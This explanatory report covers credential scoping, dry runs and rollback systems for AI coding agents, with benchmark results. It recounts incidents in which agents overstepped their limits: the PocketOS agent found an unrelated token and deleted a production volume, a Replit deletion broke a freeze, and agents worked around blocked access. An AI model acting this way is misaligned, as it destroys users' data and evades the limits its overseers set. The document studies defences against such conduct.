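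The team can create a database role, which is a login with its own rights. In the PostgreSQL database system, a role with only the "select" right can read a table but not change it, and normally only a table's owner can drop it. The Prisma wipe would have failed if the agent's role had not owned the tables. But that developer wanted the agent to change the database's structure, which requires ownership, so the agent should have had those rights only on a scratch copy. Database roles also don't protect the disk underneath, so a read-only role would not have stopped the PocketOS agent, which deleted the volume through the hosting company.

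Short-lived tokens give an agent less time to come across a valid one. If a developer changes a domain once a month and needs a token for an hour each time, one-hour tokens are valid for a total of 12 hours a year. A permanent token is valid for 8,760 hours, or 730 times as long.

Railway now offers tokens like this through OAuth, a standard way for users to give an app limited access by approving it in the browser. The user chooses which projects to share, the app requests viewer, member or admin access, and the token expires after an hour. An app can also request a refresh token to get new ones. If the app saves the refresh token in a file the agent can read, most of the benefit of expiry is lost. Expiry also doesn't limit what an agent does while a token is valid, and the PocketOS deletion took nine seconds.

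### Macaroons, which the holder can narrow

With all of these tokens, the service decides which limits are available. In *Macaroons* (2014), Birgisson, Politz and colleagues described a token that its holder can narrow without contacting the service.

The service starts with a secret key K and an identifier n, and computes a code:

T₀ = HMAC(K, n)

HMAC is a standard function that combines a key and a text into a short code. Anyone with the key can compute the code, but nobody can feasibly work backwards from the code to the key. The service gives the holder n and T₀. To add a restriction c₁, called a caveat, the holder uses the old code as the key for a new one:

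T₁ = HMAC(T₀, c₁)

The holder then passes on n, c₁ and T₁, but keeps T₀. A second caveat would produce T₂ = HMAC(T₁, c₂), and so on. When a request arrives, the service recomputes the whole chain from K. It accepts the request only if the final code matches and the request satisfies every caveat.

For the staging task, the harness could take a broad macaroon and add three caveats that limit it to the staging environment, to certain operations (reading logs, changing settings and deploying), and to use before 15:00. The agent could add more caveats but couldn't remove any, because that would require recovering an earlier code from a later one. Macaroons therefore provide the attenuation of capability systems in a form that works over a network.

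With macaroons, Crane could have limited a broad token to domain changes even though Railway's dashboard had no such option. Railway would still have had to accept macaroons and check a caveat limiting the allowed operations, and Crane would have had to store the original token somewhere the agent couldn't read.

### A broker that keeps the secret

A credential broker is a separate program that holds the token, so the agent never has it. The agent sends its requests to the broker, which checks them, attaches the token and forwards them.

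Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes a broker of this kind for git in the web version of Claude Code. The real GitHub token stays outside the sandbox. A proxy checks, for instance, that the agent is pushing only to the permitted branch, and then adds the token.

Hiding the token prevents an agent from finding a credential meant for one job and using it for another, as the PocketOS agent did. But the broker that holds the token also needs to check each request before attaching it. A broker that attached its token to every request would still have deleted the volume, making it a confused deputy like Tymshare's compiler.

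A broker can also limit what an agent can do with a broad token. If a hosting company issues only tokens with full account access, a team can put one in a broker that accepts only domain changes. Someone then has to write and maintain the broker, and remove every other copy of the token from the agent's reach.

### Someone else should hold the right to delete backups

A backup protects against a mistaken deletion only if the same mistake can't delete the backup. The PocketOS token could delete both, because deleting the volume also deleted its backup records. According to Abdelwahab, Railway keeps disaster copies at another site, whether or not the customer has set up backups.

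The account that can delete backups should therefore be separate from the one that can change the data, and ideally no agent or deployment script should use it. The agent's account could still create a backup before a risky change. Some services can also enforce a delay before backups can be deleted. Google Cloud's *About backups* describes a vault where the customer can set a minimum retention period for every backup inside. With a 30-day minimum, even the person in charge of backups couldn't delete last night's copy by mistake.

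Railway's own changes after the incident mostly concern recovery. Railway now delays the deletion of volume backups, in addition to the 48-hour delay on deleting volumes through the API. In May 2026 it added a way to restore a PostgreSQL database to an earlier moment, using an archive kept in separate storage. On the simplest set-up, Railway doesn't delete that archive until someone has reviewed the deletion.

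The backups are still tied to the volume. Railway warns that wiping a volume deletes all its backups, and recommends exporting the data as protection. The export needs to be stored somewhere the agent's credentials don't give it access to.

The tokens have changed less, although Abdelwahab promised to revisit how users choose a scope. Railway advises customers to treat a workspace token like administrator access.

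### What NIST, OWASP and the IETF advise

Official guidance agrees on the main points, though much of it is unfinished. NIST's concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) was open for comment from February to April. Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* reports that it drew more than 600 formal responses. NIST's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (SI, for "Super Intelligence", is the page's term for AI), offers a summary of those comments, and NIST is still inviting more.

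In its post on credentials, NIST advises organizations to give each agent its own identity and credentials, linked to the user it works for, instead of letting it use the user's login. It also recommends tokens that are short-lived, tightly scoped and valid for only one service. A separate identity would help prevent accidents because a service could apply different rules to the agent and its user. Railway could, for example, let Crane delete a volume but refuse the same request from Crane's agent.

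OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, includes "excessive agency" in its top ten for applications built on language models, as Rashidi notes. The 2025 entry divides this risk into too many functions, too many permissions and too much autonomy. Its example of too many permissions is a tool that only needs to read a database but logs in with an identity that can also change and delete records.

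The draft *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) calls static API keys an "antipattern" for agent identity. It requires credentials to expire and forbids giving the language model access to them. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the internet's technical standards, has adopted the draft, and a successor replaced it in September, so the details may change. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026), a proposal from Anthropic, applies the same framework to platforms that run many agents for each customer.

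The draft requires the user's task to be translated into a list of required rights before the agent asks for access, but treats the method as out of scope. This translation is the hardest step for a coding agent. For the staging task, a person or a model would still have to work out that fixing a login requires the right to deploy but not the right to delete volumes.

### The benchmark of agents under tighter limits

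Restrictions can also stop agents from finishing legitimate work. Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Denied*, measured this with 12 agents, each a pairing of a model and a harness, on the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1. Every agent tried every task three times under each of three policies:

- **Open:** the agent has full administrator rights, an unrestricted network and a writable disk.
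- **Ordinary user:** the agent loses administrator rights, but nothing else changes.
- **Strict:** the agent can contact only approved internet addresses, including a standard list of 205 domains, and can write only to a few folders. It also has no way to regain administrator rights.

Linux enforced the limits, and the agents discovered them only when something failed. Under the strict policy, every agent's success rate fell, by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and its average cost per task rose, by 16.0 to 167.3%. Grok 4.5 had the smallest drop in success rate but the largest rise in cost. GPT-5.6 Luna had the smallest rise in cost, but its success rate fell by 18.0 points.

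Seven of the tasks required something the strict policy prohibited, so the results for the other 82 are a better measure of how well agents work under that policy.

| Outcome | Open | Ordinary user | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 72.5% | 66.9% | 65.1% |
| Ran out of time | 12.0% | 14.5% | 16.4% |
| Wrong solution | 12.8% | 15.5% | 15.5% |
| Stopped early | 2.4% | 2.6% | 2.7% |

About three-quarters of the drop in success came from removing administrator rights alone. The drop was also concentrated in the 32 tasks whose published solution no longer worked under the strict policy, where success fell from 70.3% to 54.5%. On the 50 tasks whose published solution still worked, it fell only from 73.8% to 71.8%. A team could therefore find many of the problem tasks by running its usual scripts under the new limits before giving the work to an agent.

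The benchmark is only indirect evidence about tokens because it restricted the network, the disk and administrator rights, not what a credential could do at a remote service. It measured how much the limits hindered the agents, not what accidents the limits prevented. The agents also weren't told about the limits, though a team could easily tell its own agents.

How agents react to being blocked still matters. Davidovich and colleagues ran two tasks 100 times each under the strict policy and found that the extra cost came almost entirely from workarounds, such as building a blocked tool from source code. Such workarounds are harmless in a test container and often what a user would want, but the PocketOS agent was also working around an access problem when it searched for a token.

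Narrowing a credential creates more access problems, and each one gives the agent a reason to look for another credential. NIST warns that even an agent with strictly limited rights may find "orphaned credentials" and use them. A team that narrows the agent's token but leaves an old administrator token in a nearby file may gain very little, so it makes sense to remove the old tokens first.

### Why people end up with broad tokens

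Many services don't offer a token limited to the permissions a job needs. In *Recommended way to work with Railway through AI Agents*, dimau asked for a read-only token to keep an agent from deleting production data. The accepted answer was that Railway had none. It suggested using Railway's server for agents, which uses OAuth, along with written instructions to ask before doing anything destructive. Other services offer narrower credentials. Twilio's *Restricted API Keys, Conversations (classic) permissions* (2026) describes keys for its messaging service that can, for example, read conversations but not delete users.

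Even when narrower tokens exist, developers have reasons to avoid them. If a token is too narrow, it fails immediately and the developer has to find out why, while one that is too broad works and may never cause trouble. In *RAILWAY_API_TOKEN not Working*, the customer jjao solved the problem by switching from a workspace token to an account token, because the requests needed the broader one. In the older thread, pascal wanted to avoid an account token, but someone replied suggesting one "if you are having difficulties".

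Better error messages would relieve some of this pressure. If the service reported which right was missing, the developer could add that one instead of replacing the token with one that can do everything. Railway's API currently answers a refused request with "Not Authorized", without naming the missing right.

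## Can a dry run show the damage before it happens?

An agent with narrow credentials can still delete the wrong rows from a table it has permission to change. A dry run can often reveal such a mistake by showing what the command would do to the actual data without changing it. But some commands have no preview, some previews have side effects, and the data can change between the preview and the real run.

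There are four main ways to preview a command's effects. A tool can compute a plan, a server can check a request without saving it, a database can make a change and then roll it back, or a harness can run the command on a copy.

### A computed plan

HashiCorp's Terraform sets up servers, databases and networks from files that describe what should exist. According to HashiCorp's *terraform plan command*, the program reads the current state of existing resources, compares it with the files, and lists the changes that would make the two match.

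If an agent tidies those files by renaming a database's entry without recording the change as a rename, Terraform treats the old entry as removed and the new one as added. The plan therefore shows that Terraform will delete the live database and create an empty one. Neither step appears in the command that applies the change, `terraform apply`.

A user can save the plan and pass the file to `terraform apply`, which then performs only the changes listed in it. HashiCorp's *terraform apply command* explains that Terraform doesn't ask for confirmation when given a saved plan, because passing the file counts as approval, even of deletions. An agent that can both create and apply plans can therefore approve its own. A harness could let the agent create plans freely but require separate authorization to apply them.

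Coding agents also write plans in prose, but these are much less binding. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) warns that approving a plan is not blanket permission for any method. Approval also switches the session to another mode, such as auto mode. A prose plan doesn't list every change exactly, so it can't limit the agent the way a saved Terraform plan limits what Terraform applies.

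Even a computed plan can be incomplete, because some values, such as an address the cloud provider assigns, don't exist until Terraform makes the change. If a safety condition depends on one of these values, Terraform can't check it until the apply stage.

Terraform also can't preview provisioners, which are scripts or file transfers that run when it creates or deletes a resource. HashiCorp's *Use provisioners to perform post-apply operations* advises users to exhaust the alternatives first, because Terraform can't predictably model what provisioners do. OpenTofu's *Provisioners*, the documentation for an open-source offshoot of Terraform, explains that this is because they "can in principle take any action". A plan might list one new server without showing what its set-up script will do.

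### Checking a request without saving it

Kubernetes runs programs across many machines and stores a description of each program. Kubernetes' *apiserver dry run and kubectl diff* (2019) describes a server-side dry run, in which the server processes a request almost normally. It fills in default values, validates the result and sends it through admission controllers, which can change or reject it. It then returns the final description without saving it.

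A Kubernetes dry run catches invalid and forbidden requests, but it previews only the description that would be saved. It doesn't show what other parts of Kubernetes would do in response, because they act only on saved descriptions. If an agent mistakenly set the number of running copies of a website to zero, the dry run could return a valid description containing that zero, and the reader would have to realize that the site would go offline.

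Some admission controllers call outside programs, which might change something even during a dry run. Kubernetes therefore requires each program to be declared free of side effects in a dry run. Under the design in Kubernetes' *KEP-576*, the server rejects the whole dry run if it would involve a program without that declaration.

In the Prisma accident, a comparison wiped the live database. A rule that automatically allowed any command described as a preview would have let that comparison run.

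### A deletion that reports 1.2 million rows

Suppose an overnight import creates 12 duplicate bookings, and a developer asks an agent to delete them. The import has the number 418. The agent also includes bookings with no import number, in case the import failed to label some of the duplicates:

`DELETE FROM bookings WHERE import_id = 418 OR import_id IS NULL`

But the company started recording import numbers only last month, so 1.2 million older bookings have none either.

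PostgreSQL's *EXPLAIN* describes a command that shows how the database would carry out a statement, but by default its figures are only estimates. To get the real number, the harness can run the deletion inside a transaction, a group of changes that the database either saves or discards as a whole:

1. The harness starts a transaction.
2. It runs the deletion, and PostgreSQL reports 1,200,012 deleted rows. Other users can still read all of them, because the database hasn't saved the change.
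3. The harness compares this number with the 12 the developer authorized.
4. It aborts the transaction, and all the bookings remain.

The harness can decide whether to allow a deletion by comparing n, the number of rows deleted in the dry run, with E, the number the user authorized. If n ≤ E, it saves the change. Otherwise, it aborts and asks the user. In this case n is about 100,000 times E, so the harness would abort.

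E must come from a source other than the agent's query, such as the developer's request or the import log. If the agent calculated E by counting the rows that matched its own condition, E would also be 1,200,012 and the deletion would pass.

The count can also be correct even if the wrong rows were deleted. Under a stricter rule, the harness compares row IDs and saves the change only if every deleted row was authorized (D ⊆ A, where D is the set of deleted rows and A is the set of authorized rows).

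| What the query deletes | Count rule | ID rule |
|---|---|---|
| The 12 duplicates | Save | Save |
| 11 duplicates and one real booking | Save | Abort |
| The 12 duplicates and 1.2 million older bookings | Abort | Abort |

Both rules should cover other tables too. A database may be set up to delete a booking's payments along with the booking, and the row count PostgreSQL reports for the deletion doesn't include the payments.

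Some database commands can't be previewed this way. In PostgreSQL, `DROP DATABASE` can't run inside a transaction, so trying to preview it causes an error and does no harm. MySQL is more dangerous because statements such as `DROP TABLE` and `TRUNCATE TABLE` automatically commit any open transaction before they run, and rolling back afterwards doesn't undo them. An agent that tried to preview one of them would delete the data and permanently save any earlier changes it had meant to discard.

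Some effects remain after PostgreSQL aborts a transaction. According to PostgreSQL's *Sequence Manipulation Functions*, the database doesn't take back numbers it has issued from a counter, so a preview that creates invoices can leave gaps in their numbering. If a script resets the counter with `setval`, aborting the transaction doesn't undo the reset either, and new records could then clash with old ones. Nor can it undo an email or a payment that the command triggered through an outside service.

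### Running the command on a copy

A shell command may change files and databases together, so a database transaction can't preview all its effects. Wu and colleagues' reviewer, CAPER, instead runs the whole command in an isolated container. It takes a snapshot of the container, runs the command with the network off, and gives a second model a report of the effects. If that model allows the command, CAPER keeps the result, so the command runs only once. Otherwise, CAPER restores the snapshot and gives the agent the reason.

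In the `make migrate` task, the command also dropped three tables, and the report showed the database file shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes. After CAPER blocked the command, the agent backed up the database and ran only the migration script, which left the tables intact. On SABER, a benchmark of 682 development requests that could lead to harm, CAPER reduced the share ending in harm from 19.7% to 6.7%. But the agent also completed fewer tasks safely, down from 57.4% to 48.6%, and declined or paused more often.

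The median approval took 3.2 seconds, and the sandbox added about half a second to each allowed command. These delays seem acceptable for most work, though a command that takes an hour would delay the decision by an hour.

A preview's accuracy also depends on what the copy contains. In the directory-link accident, a copy of the whole disk could have shown all 55,550 deletions, including the 48,218 in the live project. If the copy had contained only the old mirror, the links would have led nowhere, and the preview would have listed just the 7,332 deletions the developer expected.

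Remote services are usually outside the copy, so Wu and colleagues turn off the network and report any attempted connection. In the PocketOS case, such a report could have shown an attempt to contact Railway, but not that the volume held production data.

Some database systems can create a branch, which *BranchBench* (2026) defines as a separate version of a database that can change independently and shares as much unchanged data as possible with the original. An agent can work on the branch, inspect the result, and then merge or discard the changes, as *Zeta-Lite* (2026) describes for a small database that runs in a browser. *Supporting Our AI Overlords* (2025) found that agents on the database service Neon created 20 times as many branches as people did and performed 50 times as many rollbacks.

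*Agentic Data Environments* (2026) tested branching with a 1,000-step search. Neon completed 3% of the steps because it limits the number of simultaneous branches, and DoltgreSQL completed 17% in two hours. A dry run needs only one branch, so these completion rates have little bearing on it. The paper's finding that many systems took seconds or minutes to create a branch is more relevant. *BranchBench* also assumes that nobody else is using the database, so it doesn't test what happens when an agent merges its changes after customers have made theirs.

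### When the data changes after the preview

A dry run shows what a command would do in the system's current state, but the real run happens later. Approval of the previewed effect covers the actual effect only if nothing relevant has changed in between.

A dry run can show the wrong damage if the data changes before the real run, as in this example adapted from PostgreSQL's *Transaction Isolation*. A table lists two web pages, the first with 9 visits and the second with 10. In the preview, a command to delete every page with exactly 10 visits deletes the second page. Each page then gets one more visit, so the same command now deletes the first page. PostgreSQL reports one deleted row both times.

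Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, looked for this problem in 66 office, travel, banking and messaging tasks for agents. In 56 of them, the agent had to check something and then act as if it were still true. Combining the check and the action into a single tool reduced the average time between them from 1.77 to 0.08 seconds.

How much this helps depends on who makes the decision. Suppose the relevant data changes at random, once every ten minutes on average. The chance of a change is about 0.3% during the longer gap and 0.01% during the shorter one. If a person takes five minutes to approve the action, the chance is 39%.

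Approval is safer when it covers both the exact list of changes and the version of the state they were computed from. The harness then makes the changes only if the state is still at that version, and otherwise makes a new preview. This check is called a version precondition. Agent libOS requires a token that works the same way before it changes a git repository.

For the duplicate bookings, the harness could store the ID and version number of each of the 12 rows in the preview. After approval, it would start a new transaction and delete a row only if both still matched. If a customer had edited one of the bookings in the meantime, only 11 rows would match, and the harness would abort. The version number has to change with every edit. The check protects only the data it covers, so if the decision also depended on a payment record, that record would need a version check too.

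The harness could instead keep the first transaction open while the developer decides. But anyone else who tried to change one of the affected bookings would have to wait, and with 1.2 million rows that could stop most of the company's work. An automatic rule can decide in a fraction of a second, while the transaction is still open, so the harness doesn't need a second run.

Terraform checks a version precondition before it applies a saved plan. According to a reply in the HashiCorp forum thread *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"*, each plan stores two values from Terraform's record of the infrastructure, an identifier for the series of records and a serial number that rises with each new record. Terraform refuses to apply the plan unless both values match the latest record.

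This check catches changes made through Terraform but can miss others. If a colleague enlarges a disk through the cloud provider's website after Terraform saves the plan, the serial number stays the same. HashiCorp recommends preventing changes outside Terraform when a team applies plans without confirmation. The precondition can also be too strict. One user in the thread described a plan that Terraform apparently treated as stale even though the content of its record hadn't changed. Having to make a new plan is less serious than missing a change, which could lead to data loss.

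### Who reads the preview?

A preview may lack facts that a person knows. At Replit, a preview could have described the deletion accurately, but only someone who knew about the freeze could have recognized that the deletion was forbidden. People also tire of approvals and can easily miss one deleted database in a list of 200 routine changes, so a preview should list deletions first.

A rule will catch that deletion every time, but only if somebody has written the rule and put it in the right place. Terraform has a setting, `prevent_destroy`, that blocks the deletion of a chosen resource. Because the setting is part of the resource's entry in the files, removing the entry also removes the protection, and HashiCorp's *lifecycle reference* warns that Terraform will then destroy the resource. An agent could do this by accident while clearing out entries that look unused. A rule that checks the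 finished plan would still catch the deletion, provided the rule is stored where the agent can't edit it.

A model can judge effects that nobody wrote a rule for. On Wu and colleagues' paired safe and dangerous tasks, its accuracy depended heavily on the information it received.

| Information given to the reviewing model | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 17.6% | 61.8% |
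| Conversation and effects predicted by a model | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| Conversation and effects observed in the container | 7.8% | 1.0% |
| Command and observed effects, without the conversation | 1.0% | 0% |

Predicting a command's effects prevented about as much harm as observing them, but a reviewer with only predictions still blocked most of the safe tasks. Running the commands mainly helped the reviewer recognize harmless ones.

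The user never wanted the destructive effect in any of these tasks, so a reviewer could do well by blocking every unexplained loss. In ordinary work, a reviewer also has to recognize when the user asked for a deletion, so the last row doesn't show that the conversation is unnecessary.

Even an accurate preview doesn't help if the model reviewing it misjudges it. When Wu and colleagues gave the observed effects to a weaker model, it blocked 4.9% of the safe tasks instead of 53.9%, but the share of dangerous tasks that ended in harm rose from 25.5% to 33.3%. The agent that proposed the command may also be a poor reviewer of it. With YoloFS, which stages file changes and shows the agent a summary, 35.3% of the same dangerous tasks ended in harm.

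## What can be rolled back, and what cannot?

Software can usually restore files or database records that an agent damages, provided the earlier state was saved where the agent can't reach it. Restoring that state is only safe if nobody has changed the data since. Software can't take back a secret someone has read or a message someone has received. A payment can be partly undone, because a refund returns the money but doesn't erase the charge.

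### A release that fails at the third step

Suppose an agent tries to release a new version of a booking site in three steps. It edits the settings files, adds a discount column to the live database, and asks the hosting company to start the new version. The third step fails, so the old version keeps running, but with changed settings and a changed database.

An atomic transaction covering all three steps would save either every change or none. Databases do this well for their own data, but no single system controls the developer's disk, the database and the hosting company. Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* that transactions can span several systems, but that long ones can slow everything down or force other transactions to roll back.

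A copy-on-write snapshot freezes the current files and puts later changes in a new layer. The system copies a file, or just the changed part, only when a program writes to it, so taking a snapshot is fast even on a large disk. The system rolls back by discarding the new layer. In this example, a snapshot of the developer's disk would restore the settings files, but the new column would remain in the database.

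Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed the saga in 1987. It splits the job into smaller transactions and pairs each with a compensation, an action meant to offset it. If transactions T₁ and T₂ succeed and T₃ fails, the system runs the compensations in reverse order, C₂ and then C₁, because later transactions may depend on earlier ones. Here C₂ would drop the discount column and C₁ would restore the old settings.

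A saga saves each step as soon as it finishes, so other people can use the result before the whole job is done. If a colleague had already entered discounts for 40 bookings, the compensating step C₂ would delete those discounts when it removed the column.

The agent may also not know whether the third step failed. If its request times out, the hosting company may have started the new version even though the agent received no reply. Dropping the column would then break the version that customers are using. *UndoBench* (2026), a benchmark with 36 workflows and 36 faults, gives the example of a payment service that charges the customer although its reply never arrives. An agent that tries again could charge the customer twice.

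Some services accept an idempotency key, a label that lets them recognize a repeated request and ignore it. Without one, the agent has to find out what the first request did before it retries or compensates. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution*, tested two models on 29 simulated cases of this kind. The models reached a verified finish in 9 of 58 runs when they had only the evidence, and in 30 of 58 when a planning program also recommended each next action.

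### YoloFS holds changes until the user accepts them

Zhong and colleagues designed YoloFS to address the failures they found in the 290 reports. It is a Linux file system that sits between the agent and the disk, and its three main parts are staging, snapshots and progressive permission.

Staging keeps the agent's changes separate from the real files. When a command opens an existing file for writing, YoloFS copies the file to a separate store and applies the changes to the copy. When a command deletes a file, YoloFS only marks it as absent. The agent's later commands use the changed version, so builds and tests work normally. At the end of the session, the user gets a list of the files the agent added, changed, renamed or deleted. The user can then commit the changes, discard them or leave them staged, but the agent can't commit them itself.

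By default, YoloFS also takes a snapshot after every command and shows the agent what that command changed. If something looks wrong, the agent can return to an earlier snapshot. YoloFS keeps the abandoned history, so the agent can also undo a mistaken return. It records this history in a journal instead of stacking layers, so ordinary file operations don't slow down as snapshots accumulate.

Progressive permission controls access to files, including reads, which no snapshot can undo. Each path has one of five rules: allow, deny, read-only, ask, or ask only before writing. A folder's rule applies to everything inside it unless a more specific rule overrides it. When a command tries to open a file marked "ask", YoloFS pauses the process and asks the user. The prompt names the file and the operation instead of showing the command. If nobody answers in time, YoloFS denies access.

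YoloFS runs only on Linux, so it couldn't have been used in the September accident, which happened on Windows. On Linux, it could have staged all 55,550 deletions and let the user discard them, including those that went through directory links, because it covers the whole disk. It couldn't have restored the databases at Replit or PocketOS, since neither was on the user's own disk.

### How well agents and users caught the damage

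Zhong and colleagues gave Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, 11 tasks in which a routine command also did hidden damage. For example, a formatting tool deleted documentation, and a program meant to check code for mistakes deleted source files. The damage came from both short, readable scripts and compiled programs. Without YoloFS, Claude Code avoided the damage in only one task, where it examined the program and asked the user before continuing.

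With YoloFS, Claude noticed the damage without being told to look for it and returned to an earlier snapshot in eight of the 11 tasks. In the other three, it saw the changes and accepted them. One deployment script copied the source code to another folder and then deleted the original, which Claude took to be normal. An installer replaced the project's settings with defaults, which Claude also accepted as reasonable. YoloFS still held these changes back, so a user could have rejected them, but the test didn't include real users.

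Eleven projects of 10 to 41 lines each are a small sample, and eight successes are compatible with a true success rate of about 39% to 94%. Wu and colleagues' larger test of YoloFS gave a broadly similar result.

A second test used 112 routine tasks, each a single operation such as copying or deleting a file.

| Set-up | Tasks completed | User interactions per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 99% | 0.4 |
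| Claude Code | 98% | 0.9 |
| Codex | 100% | 0.4 |
| Copilot | 96% | 1.3 |
| Gemini CLI | 75% | 2.2 |

YoloFS more than halved the number of times Claude Code interrupted the user, but it did no better than Codex's sandbox. The simulated user approved every request and chose "don't ask again" where possible, so these figures don't show whether people would make good decisions. The figures also count only requests that make the agent wait, which seems to exclude the final review.

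Reading and writing large files was at most 2% slower than on an ordinary Linux file system, and committing more than 100,000 files took only an extra 3.5 seconds.

### Restoring memory along with files

A running program keeps information in memory that it has read from files. If a rollback restores only the files, the program keeps using information that no longer matches the disk. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a sandbox that restores files and memory together. While the agent waits for the model's next response, DeltaBox freezes the current layer of files and a copy of the agent's process. To roll back, it switches to the saved layer and starts a new process from the saved copy.

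A checkpoint takes 10.83 milliseconds but adds no delay, because it runs while the model is responding. A rollback takes 1.86 milliseconds on average. In the same tests, the sandboxes E2B and CubeSandbox, which save a whole virtual machine, took 425 and 644 milliseconds to restore one.

This speed matters most for agents that repeatedly backtrack while trying many solutions. On the coding benchmark SWE-bench, DeltaBox cut the share of running time spent saving and restoring state from 39–51% to 1–2%. A developer who needs one rollback a month would hardly notice a half-second difference. Dong and colleagues did not test whether DeltaBox prevents accidents, and it doesn't restore files outside the task's repository or anything on a remote service.

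To save memory, DeltaBox can skip most of the checkpoint after a command that only reads files, which it recognizes from an allowlist. This is a sensible use of a string filter because DeltaBox still records the changed files if it wrongly treats a command as read-only, so the mistake doesn't lose the developer's work.

### What existing checkpoints cover

Many agent products already have checkpoints, but they save different things. According to Dong and colleagues, the coding agents SWE-agent and OpenHands reset the project with git, which doesn't restore running processes. Zhong and colleagues point out that git also misses files outside the repository and files the user has told it to ignore, which are often sensitive or very large. Git stores its history in an ordinary folder that an agent can delete, as happened in the September accident.

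E2B and CubeSandbox restore the files and memory of their virtual machines. Workflow tools such as LangGraph also save checkpoints. Google's Gemini CLI has begun to include them too, according to *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (Yan, 2025). But *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) notes that restoring an agent's memory doesn't undo an email, a booking or a change to a remote service.

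Before relying on a checkpoint, a developer should find out whether it includes changes made through the shell, since the harness may be unable to determine in advance which files a shell command will change.

### Rollbacks that wait for an error

Yan built a sandbox that treats each command as a transaction. It blocks commands on a denylist and runs known harmless ones directly. Before any other command, it copies the project folder, and it restores the copy if the command returns an error code. In tests, it blocked all 20 attempts to run a forbidden command and restored the folder after all 20 failed attempts.

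But a command that deletes the wrong files usually reports success, so the sandbox would discard its copy and leave the files deleted. Copying a 250-megabyte project also increased the time to install a package from 4.69 to 6.51 seconds. Yan reports 14.5% overhead, but these times imply about 39%.

Robust Agent Compensation, or RAC, applies the saga idea to tool calls. It logs every call. If one fails, RAC retries it, then looks for an alternative tool. If neither works, it compensates for the completed calls in reverse order, for example by offsetting "book flight" with "cancel flight". The developer or the tool's maker can specify these pairs, or a language model can try to work them out.

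In the hardest test, an agent had to book flights for three people. The third booking always failed, so the agent had to cancel the first two. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, RAC left no bookings behind in two of three runs, while the earlier system SagaLLM did so in one, and ordinary agents never did. With the stronger GPT-5.4, every system failed all three runs. With Gemini, RAC used about 189,000 tokens per run, roughly twice as many as SagaLLM, but took less than half as long.

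If RAC can't find a compensation for a tool, it treats the tool as having no side effects. That works for printing a message but is dangerous for deleting a disk, because RAC would undo everything else and leave the disk deleted. Perera and colleagues acknowledge that this is a simplification, but argue that raising an error every time would interfere with normal work.

*STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of agents that repair faults in cloud services. According to *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026), the system treats each attempted repair as a transaction and keeps a stack of the actions taken. It uses a measure of the fault's severity to decide whether to keep the repair or have an undo agent reverse it. This is better than relying on error codes, because a command can run without error and still make things worse.

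Chen and colleagues found that STRATUS's success rate on two benchmarks was at least 1.5 times that of earlier agents. The success rate measures successful repairs, not prevented damage. A severity score also probably wouldn't change if an agent deleted a backup that nobody needed yet.

In the Replit, PocketOS and September accidents, the damaging operation apparently worked as designed and caused harm without producing an error, so a rollback triggered by an error would have done nothing.

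### Holding back what can't be undone

Suppose the agent releasing the booking site also emails customers to announce the discounts. If the release then fails, no compensation can unsend the email. Atomix avoids this by delaying such actions until the rest of the job has succeeded.

One approach sorts tool calls by whether their effects can be undone or delayed. It runs reversible actions immediately and compensates for them if the job fails. It holds back irreversible actions, such as emails and transfers, and changes that can easily wait, such as some file writes. While an action is held, the agent receives a placeholder reply that it is queued.

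Mohammadi and colleagues tested this with 500 jobs that had to be cancelled, each involving an email that should not have gone out.

| Method | Emails sent by mistake, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Saga compensation | 400 |
| Restoring a checkpoint and retrying | 200 |
| Atomix | 0 |
| Atomix with the email tool misclassified | 300 |

Two older methods also sent none, but they needed more custom code for the email tool. In a matching set of jobs that should have gone ahead, every method delivered all 500 emails, so Atomix didn't get to zero by blocking everything.

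Atomix had less of an advantage in recovering from ordinary faults. When 30% of tool calls went wrong in a customer service benchmark, it finished 17 of 30 tasks cleanly, compared with 16 for restoring a checkpoint and at most two for any other method.

Atomix adds a tiny delay to each call, but someone has to write about 17 lines of code for each tool and classify its effects correctly. Classification would be hard for a coding agent's shell, because the same tool can list a folder, send an email or erase a disk. Code that classified each command by its text would be another string filter, and it would lack the same facts that a denylist lacks.

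Atomix also can't guarantee that two irreversible actions will either both happen or both not happen. If it sends an email and then a bank transfer fails, the email has already gone. Mohammadi and colleagues point out that only the services could prevent this, by supporting a shared transaction.

| System | What it can restore | What starts a rollback | Where it was tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| YoloFS | Files on the machine, until the user commits | The agent or the user | 11 damaging and 112 routine file tasks |
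| DeltaBox | Files in the task's repository and process memory | The program running the agent | Coding searches and model training |
| Yan's sandbox | The project folder | An error code | 80 scripted attempts |
| STRATUS | Changes made during an attempted repair | The severity measure | Two benchmarks of cloud faults |
| Atomix | Actions with a working compensation, or ones still held back | A failed step, outdated data or a veto | Customer service tasks and cancelled emails |
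| RAC | Actions with a known compensation | A failed call or another detected error | Customer service and planning tasks |

No two of these systems were evaluated on the same test, so the results don't show which would prevent the most damage. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of research on reliability, found that evidence for rollback and similar practices in agent applications comes mainly from code repositories and test systems. It found only one study of agent applications in production.

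### Five classes of reversibility

A harness could decide whether to run an action based on how reversible it is. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, November 2026) provides a scale for this. The examples below are the paper's draft ratings for git and database tools.

| Class | Meaning | Example | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | No effect | Viewing staged changes in git | Run |
| R1 | Exactly restorable | Making a git commit | Run, then notify the user |
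| R2 | Another action can offset it at a known cost | Creating a database table | Ask, or use an approved budget |
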